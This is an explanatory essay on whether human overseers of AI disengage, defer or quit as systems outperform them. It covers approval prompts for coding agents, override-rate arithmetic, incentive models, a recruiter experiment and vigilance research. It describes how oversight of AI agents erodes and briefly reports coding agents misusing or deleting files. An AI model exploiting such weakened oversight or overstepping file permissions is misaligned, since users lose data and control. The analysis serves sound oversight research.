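# Do people abandon the job of overseeing AI when it outperforms them?

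## Oversight jobs and the three ways they can be abandoned

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Radiologists do this when they reread scans that software has sorted, as do company directors when they read the quarterly figures from an automated lending desk. An everyday example is a programmer using a coding agent, a language-model program that edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Before many of its steps, the agent stops and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow one specific action. The programmer reads the command and answers yes or no, and the agent continues or tries something else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a long session can bring hundreds of these prompts.

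In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, one practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Just under half of the people who answered the survey's questions on prompts said they read the requests carefully, and a fifth said they approve by default. Agents keep improving, and on some tasks they already do better work than the person who approves it.

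The programmer is an overseer, someone whose job is to check an AI system's work or actions and who has some power to correct or stop them. A capability gap is the difference in ability when the system is better at the task than the overseer. The question is whether a growing gap leads overseers to abandon the job, and how. They could quit, stay in the job but stop checking, or keep checking but let the system proceed even when they disagree. Researchers have much better evidence that overseers stop checking than that any have quit because the system surpassed them, so the two should be considered separately.

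### Four kinds of oversight work

Approving single actions, as the programmer does, lets the overseer stop an action before it takes effect, but this helps only if the overseer can tell from the request what the effect will be. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

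A control-room operator monitors a running system and intervenes only when something looks wrong. Programmers can monitor coding agents in the same way, since the agents commonly display a log of their steps, but few seem to do it steadily. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom never went out of their way to read an agent's reasoning while it worked. These developers noticed trouble by cruder signs, such as a run that had gone on too long. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, however, 69.2% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. The two findings are largely compatible, because a programmer can stop a runaway agent without having watched it closely, and the interviewed developers had cut their work into small tasks that finished before there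 was much to watch.

In reviewing finished work, the overseer reads the changed code or the drafted report and accepts it, corrects it or sends it back. The same developers talked about this form of oversight more than any other, and one of their main complaints was feeling distant from code they had not written. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size first had to spend quite some time understanding the code.

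Directing an organisation that uses AI is an indirect form of oversight. A board member or agency head seldom sees individual outputs, but sets objectives, reads aggregate results, and can replace the managers or cancel the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels. A human is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring for exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. These labels don't clearly cover the review of finished work, though the programmers do much of their checking at that stage.

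For Dhanorkar and colleagues, oversight also includes the instructions that developers write for an agent beforehand and the plans they make with it. This work prevents errors rather than catching them, so it lies mostly outside the question of abandoned checking. But a developer who has planned well may have good reason to check less afterwards. One person can also hold several of these jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects a single report and also passes the pattern of errors on to the people who can retrain the tool.

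The signs of neglect differ by job. An approver who has stopped reading still leaves a complete record of approvals, while a monitor's inattention may not show until something breaks. Reviewers leave timestamps and comments, and directors leave minutes, but these records don't prove that anyone understood the material.

### Exit, disengagement and deference

Exit means that a person leaves or declines an oversight job, or that an employer leaves the post unfilled. Staffing records show vacancies, turnover and refused appointments, but usually not the motive. People also leave jobs over pay, hours and bad managers, so high turnover among overseers would be evidence that they leave because the AI outperforms them only if turnover rose as the system improved, or if it exceeded turnover in similar jobs with a weaker system.

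Disengagement means staying in the job but putting less effort or attention into checking. An overseer may understand the system well and have a working stop button within reach, but still not check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer: power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. It treats sustained motivation as a neglected part of how employers design the work. The time an overseer spends on each item can reveal disengagement, but the share of known errors the overseer catches is a better measure, since an expert may need ten seconds where a novice needs ten minutes.

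Asking people is a poor substitute. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial or no understanding.

Some programmers switch off the approval prompts altogether, a setting often called "YOLO mode". This is better described as disengagement from one kind of oversight than as exit, because the programmer keeps the job and may still read the finished code.

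Deference means forming a judgement and then accepting the system's answer over it. A doctor may study a scan for ten minutes, suspect a tumour, see that the software rules it out, and sign off on the software's reading. The doctor has made an effort, and deferring is justified if the software is right more often than the doctor in such cases. But in the file, the doctor's signature looks the same as that of a colleague who never opened the scan.

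The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that operators who feel unqualified to challenge a system tend to defer to its apparent expertise, and that when they accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It adds that operators may accept an output, whether or not they believe it, because they fear the consequences of overriding the system if it later proves right. An example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody and frequently followed the tool. How often they should have followed it depends on how often it was right, which can't be inferred from how often they agreed with it.

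### Override rates and their limits

The same difficulty affects the most common statistic in this field, the override rate, which is the share of outputs that an overseer rejects or changes. Suppose an overseer handles 1,000 outputs and overrides 20, a rate of 2%. Interpreting that rate requires two more quantities. The error rate, p, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the overseer finds and corrects a given error. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses both to model payments for checking. An output stays wrong only if the system errs and the overseer misses the error, so the final share of wrong outputs is p(1 − q), and the final accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q).

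Here are four overseers who each override 20 outputs in 1,000. The figures for random rejection are averages.

| System | What the overseer does | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors let through | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2% | Reads everything and finds every error | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 2% | Rejects 20 at random, unread | 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| p = 10% | Reads, but finds one error in five | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
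| p = 10% | Rejects 20 at random, unread | 100 | 2 | 98 | 18 |

A 2% override rate is thus what perfect review of a good system produces, and also what no review at all produces. (Random rejection is less far-fetched than it sounds. An overseer with a quota to fill, or a dislike of long answers, comes close to it.) It helps to know the system's accuracy, but that does not settle the matter, as the two overseers of the 2% system show. If f is the chance that the overseer rejects a sound output, then

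override rate = pq + (1 − p)f

and even after someone has measured p, there are two unknowns left in one equation.

Changes in the rate are ambiguous for the same reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, borrows a distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well an overseer tells flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting the work. A stern memo from management might double the override rate just by lowering the amount of evidence people require. They would reject more flawed work and more sound work, without getting better at telling them apart.

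Estimating q directly requires knowing where the errors are. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing whether a firm meets a legal duty of oversight. An auditor can complete a checklist of items such as training and a stop button, or can study whether the overseers detect erroneous outputs and override them accurately. The checklist takes few resources, but an auditor who relies on it may certify oversight that catches nothing. The study takes far more resources, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. Seeded errors, which are known errors placed among the normal outputs, are one way to run such a test during ordinary work. The share of seeded errors caught gives an estimate of q, and the share of known sound items rejected gives f.

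### Two effects of a capability gap

As a system becomes better than its overseer at the task, p falls because the system makes fewer mistakes. But q will probably fall too, because the remaining mistakes tend to be subtle or to lie in the parts of the task that the overseer understands least.

In an invented example, an old system errs on 10% of its outputs and its overseer catches 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, the overseer corrects 80, and 20 errors get through. A stronger replacement errs on only 2%, but the overseer now catches only a fifth of the errors, so 20 outputs are wrong, the overseer corrects 4, and 16 get through. The system makes 80% fewer errors, but the final work contains only 20% fewer. If the error rate had fallen only to 4%, 32 errors would have got through, more than with the weaker system. In general, the final work gets worse whenever the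 share of errors the overseer misses grows by a larger factor than the system's error rate shrinks. The overseer's own contribution also drops from 80 corrections to 4, which matters a good deal if overseers are paid by results.

Yin and colleagues assume that q rises with effort and that full effort finds every error. That may be roughly true for labelling photographs. It fails when the AI is far enough ahead of the overseer, because even the most diligent person might then find only three errors in ten. A measured q of 0.2 could therefore come from someone who has stopped trying or from someone who is trying hard and is close to their limit. Money, rest or shorter shifts might help the first person but would do very little for the second. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to give overseers ample time and a strong reason to try, then see whether q recovers. q can also be low for reasons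 unrelated to ability. A programmer who approves `python3 setup.py` may be a better engineer than the agent, but the prompt still doesn't show what the script will do.

A system can also be very reliable without being more capable than its overseer. An autopilot rarely fails to hold an aircraft at a set altitude, but the pilot can do the same thing by hand and can see a wrong altitude on the dial, so p is tiny while q stays high as long as the pilot is paying attention. Conversely, an agent may write code in a language the programmer barely reads, and do it better than the programmer could, but still be wrong often. Most of the older research on monitoring comes from settings like the cockpit. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews work on operators of highly automated systems, who pay less attention, notice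 failures late and struggle to take back control. That work is directly relevant to how a small p affects attention, but it leaves open whether an attentive overseer could find the errors of a system that outclasses them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits, already described both halves of the problem. In its account, designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

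Automation removes the practice that operators need in order to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent a long time watching may have become a beginner again. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators on manual control might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but someone who must step in at once can't. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they face the hardest cases with the least practice. Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of monitors relied on skills they had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, might therefore need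 the largest investment in training.

Monitoring is difficult even apart from the limits of attention. A firm installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then expects the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the firm brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see what standard the operator should use. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". This is the same fall in q, which Bainbridge described for industrial controllers four decades before coding agents.

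The impossibility is partly a matter of speed. The paper grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, so an overseer who reviews finished work avoids part of the problem. But more time does not help an overseer who could not follow the reasoning at any pace. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, where the user is usually also the overseer, and argues that long use of such systems weakens the abilities that oversight needs. It is a position paper that draws together existing studies of skill loss and overreliance, and it does not follow overseers as their agents improve.

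Bainbridge says much less about exit. She calls monitoring without the chance to keep up one's skills one of the worst types of job, because it is very boring but very responsible, and says it lowers workers' status on and off the site. She also links low job satisfaction to absenteeism. None of this is evidence that operators resigned because the machine was better than they were. In the paper's one story of open resistance, managers at an automated plant had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

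## Why rewards for accuracy buy less checking as AI improves

Bainbridge's operators had a boring job and fading skills. A reviewer with neither problem may still check less as a system improves, because checking takes effort and finds fewer errors per hour. The employer could offer a bonus for accurate work. Economists have calculated how large the bonus must be to keep reviewers checking, and under the most familiar kinds of pay it grows very quickly as errors become rare.

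Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. According to Wharton's summary of their research, a firm may get its best results from a person and an AI working together but still find it too expensive to keep the person vigilant. Yin and colleagues generalised the argument, and readers can work through a simple version of their model by hand.

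### The reviewer's choice

The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e) that rises faster as effort increases. The probability of catching an AI error, q(e), now rises with effort, with diminishing returns. Final accuracy becomes 1 − p(1 − q(e)), where p is still the AI's error rate. The employer can't see effort, only which outputs turned out to be correct, and bases pay on that. Pay can't be negative, so the employer can withhold a bonus but can't fine the reviewer. The reviewer knows p and the pay rule, and picks the effort that maximises expected pay minus the cost of effort.

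If the AI is wrong with probability p, a reviewer who does nothing still submits correct work with probability 1 − p, so even perfect checking raises accuracy by no more than p.

Suppose that q(e) = e, that c(e) = e²/2, and that the employer pays a reward R for each correct output. The reviewer's expected gain per output is

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

Extra effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by Rp per unit, at a marginal cost of e. The reviewer therefore stops at e = Rp, or at full effort if Rp is above 1. To get e = 0.5, which catches half of the AI's errors, the employer has to set R = 0.5/p.

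| Error rate p | Reward R | Expected pay per output | Same, if the reviewer never checks | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Loss per error at which the pay breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

The last column compares paying the reviewer with releasing the AI's work unreviewed, in units of the reviewer's effort. At p = 0.1, the employer spends 4.75 units per output to prevent 0.05 errors, which is worthwhile only if each error costs at least 95 units. If a full check takes effort worth $5 to the reviewer, one unit is $10, and the break-even loss per error goes from $950 at p = 0.1 to almost $10 million at the other end of the column.

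The break-even loss is 1/p² − 1/(2p), so it grows roughly as 1/p². One factor of 1/p arises because errors are rarer, so each check prevents less harm. An employer who could watch the reviewer and pay only for effort would face that factor too, but its break-even losses would be only 2.5, 25 and 250. The other factor arises because an employer who pays for results pays R for every output the AI got right by itself. In the bottom row, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it earns 499.50, and one who checks the outputs earns 499.75.

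Accepting less checking hardly helps, because even a minimal amount is worth paying for only if an error costs more than (1 − p)/p², which is 90, 9,900 or 999,000 in the three cases. Fines or legal liability would be much cheaper, because they apply only to the rare bad output, but they are ruled out because pay in the model cannot fall below zero.

The same calculation applies to a reliable autopilot even without a capability gap, because it requires only that the error rate p be low. A capability gap raises the required reward further. If full effort catches only one error in five, then q(e) = 0.2e, and at p = 0.01 the reward needed for half effort rises from 50 to 250. At half effort, the reviewer catches a tenth of the errors instead of half, and the break-even loss rises from 9,950 to 247,750.

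### Other ways of paying for accuracy

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond these formulas. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is risk-neutral, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to keep effort above any fixed level. A linear rule pays the same amount for every correct output, including the many that the AI gets right without the reviewer's help. As the AI improves, the reviewer can affect fewer outputs, so the employer has to raise the rate to maintain effort, and the higher rate also applies to the outputs the AI got right on its own.

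An employer might pay mainly for those last points, for example with a bonus above 99% accuracy. It might also spot-check a few random outputs or pay reviewers for agreeing with each other. A second theorem shows that under all of these rules, the required pay still grows without bound as the AI's error rate p approaches zero, provided that pay depends only on which outputs are correct and never falls when more of them are. When the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the same effort changes the final accuracy by only a tenth as much, so pay must rise ten times as steeply with accuracy over the remaining range. Each halving of p therefore adds at least a fixed amount to the required pay.

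The guaranteed growth is much slower here. For a risk-neutral reviewer, it is proportional to log(1/p), which triples as p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while 1/p grows a hundredfold.

This second result also has a weakness, because the proof requires one fixed pay rule to sustain effort at every value of p, but an employer who installs a better system can write a new contract. Suppose at p = 0.001 the employer pays a bonus of 824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs that is entirely correct, and nothing for single outputs. The AI on its own makes an average of one error per batch. The reviewer again chooses e = 0.5, but the expected cost is about 500 per batch instead of 500 per output, because one bonus motivates a thousand checks. The break-even loss falls from 999,500 to about 1,000.

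The batches have to keep growing as p falls, or the required pay rises sharply again. A reviewer who puts in the expected effort still loses the whole bonus about 39% of the time, and most people would want extra pay to accept that risk. The employer must also establish that all 1,000 outputs are correct, which may take the same checking it was trying to buy. The linear result holds, but the general result does not show that any payment based on accuracy must become unaffordable. Yin and colleagues' remedy is to add seeded errors, so that the reviewer has something to find however good the AI is.

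### Why the model predicts shirking and unfilled posts

In this model, a reviewer who finds checking pointless stops checking but has no reason to quit. Pay is never negative and not checking takes no effort, so the reviewer can keep the job and collect whatever the AI's accuracy earns. If employers did pay enough to keep reviewers checking, oversight jobs would become more attractive as AI improved.

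Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, derive a similar effect for investment projects in which a person and an AI do different tasks. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer must pay the worker a larger "agency rent", meaning pay beyond what compensates for the effort. In their model, AI can raise both these rents and the demand for workers.

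The employer is the one with a reason to abandon oversight. When an error costs less than the break-even loss, the firm does better without an overseer. According to Wharton's account of Bastani and Cachon's work, a firm may rationally run the AI alone and accept occasional failures, delay adopting the better AI, or deliberately choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

They suggest that firms would do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the example above, suppose that p averages 0.01, but all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the work, where p is 0.1. The employer can then offer R = 5 on that tenth and nothing on the rest. It pays 475 per 1,000 outputs instead of 49,750 and still catches half the errors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment based on a similar idea. One group of participants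 earned a fixed bonus for correct classifications they made independently, while another earned no bonus on items where the AI was sufficiently confident. This works only if the AI's confident answers are reliable, since nobody has a reason to look for errors in them.

Besides changing rewards, an organisation can change whether the person or the AI makes the final decision. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The AI's choice may be closer to what the organisation wants, but people work harder to learn about the options when they can act on what they learn. In their model, an organisation that needs this effort does better to give the person authority and invest less in the AI's reliability. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations "need to change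 the way they motivate people" when AI does part of the job.

Authority can thus partly replace a bonus as a reason to check the AI's work, at least for a person who cares about the outcome. A reviewer who may only approve or reject has less of this motive than someone who decides with the AI as an adviser. But giving people authority to keep them interested does more harm as the AI's lead grows, because they will sometimes use it to make a worse choice than the AI's.

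### Delegating the work and checking it afterwards

In Yin and colleagues' model, the AI always produces the first version. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) lets the worker choose between doing the task by hand, delegating it to the AI and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task. The benefit of checking is again multiplied by the AI's error rate, so the more accurate the AI is, the more skilled at checking a worker must be for any checking to be worthwhile. Under the paper's formulas, raising the AI's success rate from 65% to 95% makes the required skill seven times higher.

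The change in behaviour can be abrupt. In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks by hand and the AI on 65%. A worker who is poor at checking does everything by hand when a task takes less than 1.4 units of effort, and above that delegates everything and checks nothing. A tiny increase in the effort of manual work can therefore cut the success rate by ten percentage points. The worker is better off delegating at that point because they value the saved effort more than the lost successes, but the employer loses more from each failure and may disagree. This harm can occur even when the AI is less accurate than the worker, as it is here.

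Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched an expert panel on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician matched the panel in 39.5% of cases and took 117 seconds per case instead of 173. The fit implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. This is an illustration based on one person, and the 9% assumes that the clinician started from the AI's answer and then checked it. Someone reading an X-ray could just as well consider the image and the AI's answer together.

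Less checking can also be the right choice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with a fixed number of hours, who can use time saved on one project to start another. As the AI improves, a worker who knows how good it is reviews each project less, finishes more projects and has more successes in total.

In the model, problems start when the worker overrates the AI. Suppose each project takes an hour to set up, and an hour of review fixes a wrong output with probability 63%, with diminishing returns after that. In an eight-hour day, a worker without AI gets about 2.5 successes. An AI that is right 20% of the time raises this to 2.8 if the worker spends the right amount of time on review. But a worker who believes the AI is right half the time skips review and rushes through eight projects, of which 1.6 succeed. If that belief were true, skipping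 review would be the best policy and would produce four successes.

Qi and Wang treat a failed project as worth zero, so the worker loses only time when a project fails. That assumption may be reasonable for a batch of sales letters. But a coding agent can delete a customer's files, so the right amount of checking would be higher, and trusting the agent too much would do more damage than it does in the model.

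### Dell'Acqua's recruiters

The best-known test of these ideas is a field experiment on hiring. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform and paid them an average of $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 résumés and decided whom to interview for a software job, based only on their mathematical ability. The résumés described real people whose numeracy an OECD survey had measured, so each decision had a correct answer.

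Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, and the instructions stated the system's accuracy. The "good AI" was right about 85% of the time, the "bad AI" about 75%, and the "perfect" one always. Recruiters practiced on the first 12 résumés, with feedback. The results below cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each result for a group with AI is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect.

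| Group | AI's own accuracy | Correct decisions | Score out of 10, weighted by confidence | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Bad AI | 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Good AI | 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect AI | over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the good AI "fell asleep at the wheel" and so did worse than those with the bad one. The evidence on accuracy is weak, because the two groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. The difference in the confidence-weighted score is more convincing, though chance alone would still produce one that large in about one experiment in twenty.

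The difference in time is much clearer, and it partly fits the effort model. If effort is proportional to the error rate, as in e = Rp, recruiters with the good AI should put in 15/25, or 60%, of the effort of those with the bad AI. They spent 62% of the time. But the same formula implies almost no effort with the perfect AI, and that group spent just as long as the good-AI group. Neither group was significantly quicker than recruiters with no AI. So the experiment shows that a weak AI made people slow down, but it gives little evidence that a strong one made them work less than they would have alone. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, hardly differed between groups.

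The good-AI group's score of 74% is a bigger problem for the idea that recruiters fell asleep. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have scored about 85%. Instead, they rejected about a quarter of the AI's recommendations, which on balance made their work worse. Even when recruiters knew that an AI was more than 99% accurate, they rejected its recommendations about 15% of the time.

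Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the AI more often lowered accuracy among recruiters with the good or bad AI. The estimate assumes that the AI's quality affected accuracy only by changing how often recruiters followed it. That assumption fails because the AI's quality also changed how long they looked at each résumé. In addition, the bad-AI group agreed with its AI only 53% of the time. If those recruiters had ignored it completely, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time. Either they deliberately disagreed with the AI, or their mistakes were related to the AI's in a way the paper doesn't explore.

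Poor weighing of the AI's advice explains the good-AI result at least as well as low effort does. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and others in which radiologists did no better on average with an AI's help than without it, even though the AI outperformed about three-quarters of them. They paid attention to its predictions but made two mistakes that a bonus for effort wouldn't fix: they gave the predictions too little weight, and they didn't account for often looking at the same information as the AI.

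The experiment also changed both how often the AI was wrong and how its accuracy compared with the recruiters'. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, about as often as the bad AI and much less often than the good AI. Recruiters with the good AI may have spent less time because errors were rarer, or because they had less hope of finding them. Dell'Acqua's model leaves out the second possibility by assuming that anyone who makes the effort reaches the right answer, which wasn't true of recruiters who were right only 72% of the time.

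The AI's effect may have depended on the recruiters' experience. The bad AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points among recruiters with long hiring experience and by 0.4 points among the rest. The perfect AI raised them by 10.9 points among the experienced recruiters and by 16.8 points among the rest. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced people think for themselves, which helps when the AI is mediocre and hurts when it is excellent. This is plausible, but the differences are small next to their margins of error.

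The study is still a working paper. It deserves its fame because it randomised the quality of the AI, which few studies do. But it followed each recruiter for only one paid session, so it can't show whether anyone would have left the job.

### What reviewers know and care about

Dell'Acqua told the recruiters the AI's error rate, which the model of Yin and colleagues requires reviewers to know. Most overseers have to guess it, and their effort depends on the guess. With R = 50 and a true p of 0.01, a reviewer who believes p is 0.001 puts in a tenth of the intended effort, while one who believes it is 0.02 checks everything. Employers who want checking therefore benefit when reviewers distrust the AI, at least while those reviewers can tell good work from bad. Qi and Wang doubt that experience will correct mistaken beliefs about the error rate, because an AI's quality varies so much between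 tasks and new versions arrive within months. A reviewer who has stopped checking also misses most of the errors that would change their mind.

The models also assume that reviewers work only for money, which probably wasn't true of Dell'Acqua's recruiters. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, ten more percentage points were worth $2, yet the bad-AI group spent about five extra minutes on the 32 résumés. They may have wanted to get the answers right, or to earn a good rating or more work from the same client. Many freelancers on the platform said that satisfying clients was their main goal.

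Bonuses don't reliably raise accuracy either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters working without AI help scored 67.3% with no accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With two kinds of AI assistance, raters who could earn a bonus scored slightly lower than those who couldn't. Perhaps the bonus was too small, or the raters were already trying as hard as they could. Either way, the result doesn't fit well with a theory that higher pay increases effort and thereby improves accuracy.

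Professional pride could keep reviewers checking as AI improves, depending on what they are proud of. Pride in catching errors acts like a larger R, because it is multiplied by p and fades as errors become rare. Pride in having checked properly doesn't depend on p. A reviewer who would be ashamed to sign an unread report feels that way whether or not it contains a mistake, so this pride maintains a minimum level of effort that doesn't fall as the AI gets better. The theorems assume that all effort is a cost, so they don't cover effort that people would make for its own sake.

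Fear of blame is closer to the first kind of pride. The expected blame for skipping a check is the chance of a missed error times the penalty for it, so it falls as p falls unless the penalty grows. The penalty may well grow, because a rare failure attracts more attention than a routine one. Fear of blame can also lead people to approve the system's output because they are afraid of overriding it wrongly, as the EDPS described.

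## How attention fades when errors are rare

The reviewers in the economic models choose how hard to look, and a large enough reward would make them look harder. But people also miss rare errors while trying to find them, and the record of missed errors looks the same whether the cause is low effort or fading attention. Someone whose attention drifts after twenty minutes may need a break or a different task rather than a bonus.

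Since the 1940s, psychologists have used radar screens, luggage X-rays and simulated cockpits to study how attention fades when people watch for rare signals. In most of these experiments, the watchers could recognise the signal when they noticed it, so there was no capability gap.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). In his laboratory test, a pointer moved around a clock face in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. The watcher only had to report the double jumps. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* (2022) used a modern version in which a dot moved every two seconds for about 33 minutes and made 32 double jumps, so roughly 3% of its moves were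 signals. Mackworth's test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* (2022) notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to complete without mistakes.

People monitoring for signals detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that the decline was robust after half an hour in Mackworth's experiments. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, reports that most of the decline usually occurs in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. If the same holds for a programmer watching an agent's log, most of the decline would occur well before the end of a long shift.

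Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If the watchers had decided to slack off, some should have responded to the urging. This is fairly good evidence that the decline is not just reluctance, although an instruction is a weaker incentive than money.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what changes in the watcher. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity falls. Klein and Feltmate describe a third possibility, that watchers stop attending for a while because they look away, doze or think about something else. During these lapses they report no signals, real or false. Over a whole session, this is hard to distinguish from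 a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, so counts of hits and false alarms may not show whether the watcher was cautious or inattentive.

### Rare targets in visual search

The double jump of a clock hand in a vigilance test lasts only a moment, but a reviewer can look at a scan or a page of code for as long as they want. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) draws this distinction between vigilance tests and the work of radiologists, who find at most three or four cancers in every 1,000 women screened in North America.

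People miss more targets when targets are rare, a pattern that became known as the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage for target objects. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but did not reliably lose sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results, a common sign of publication bias. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2–5% of displays, so they are weak evidence about how people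 would oversee an AI that errs once in a thousand outputs.

This kind of shift can be sensible. Let p now be the share of bags that contain a target. To get the most answers right, a searcher should report a target only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely with a target as without one. That threshold is 1 when half the bags contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does.

Suppose a hypothetical searcher misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the other bags when p = 50%. In the standard model, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, raising the likelihood-ratio threshold to 99 makes this person miss 53% of targets at p = 1%, but cuts false alarms to about 0.1%. In 1,000 bags, the searcher now makes between six and seven mistakes, about five of them misses. The old threshold would have produced 70 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms.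 Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets, well below the 53% in this example.

But one kind of mistake is usually worse than the other. If a missed weapon is 99 times as bad as a needless search, the best threshold goes back to 1, and the searcher should not become any more reluctant to report targets. An employer who pays for overall accuracy, as in the contracts of Yin and colleagues, therefore gives reviewers a reason to shift their threshold in the wrong direction.

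People don't seem to make this adjustment entirely on purpose. It was larger in experiments that told searchers after every display whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "absent" answers teaches people to expect another. Sometimes pressing the "absent" key becomes a physical habit, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that searchers also look at fewer objects before giving up. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), distributing rewards unequally helped people find rare targets, but rarity influenced the search more than reward did.

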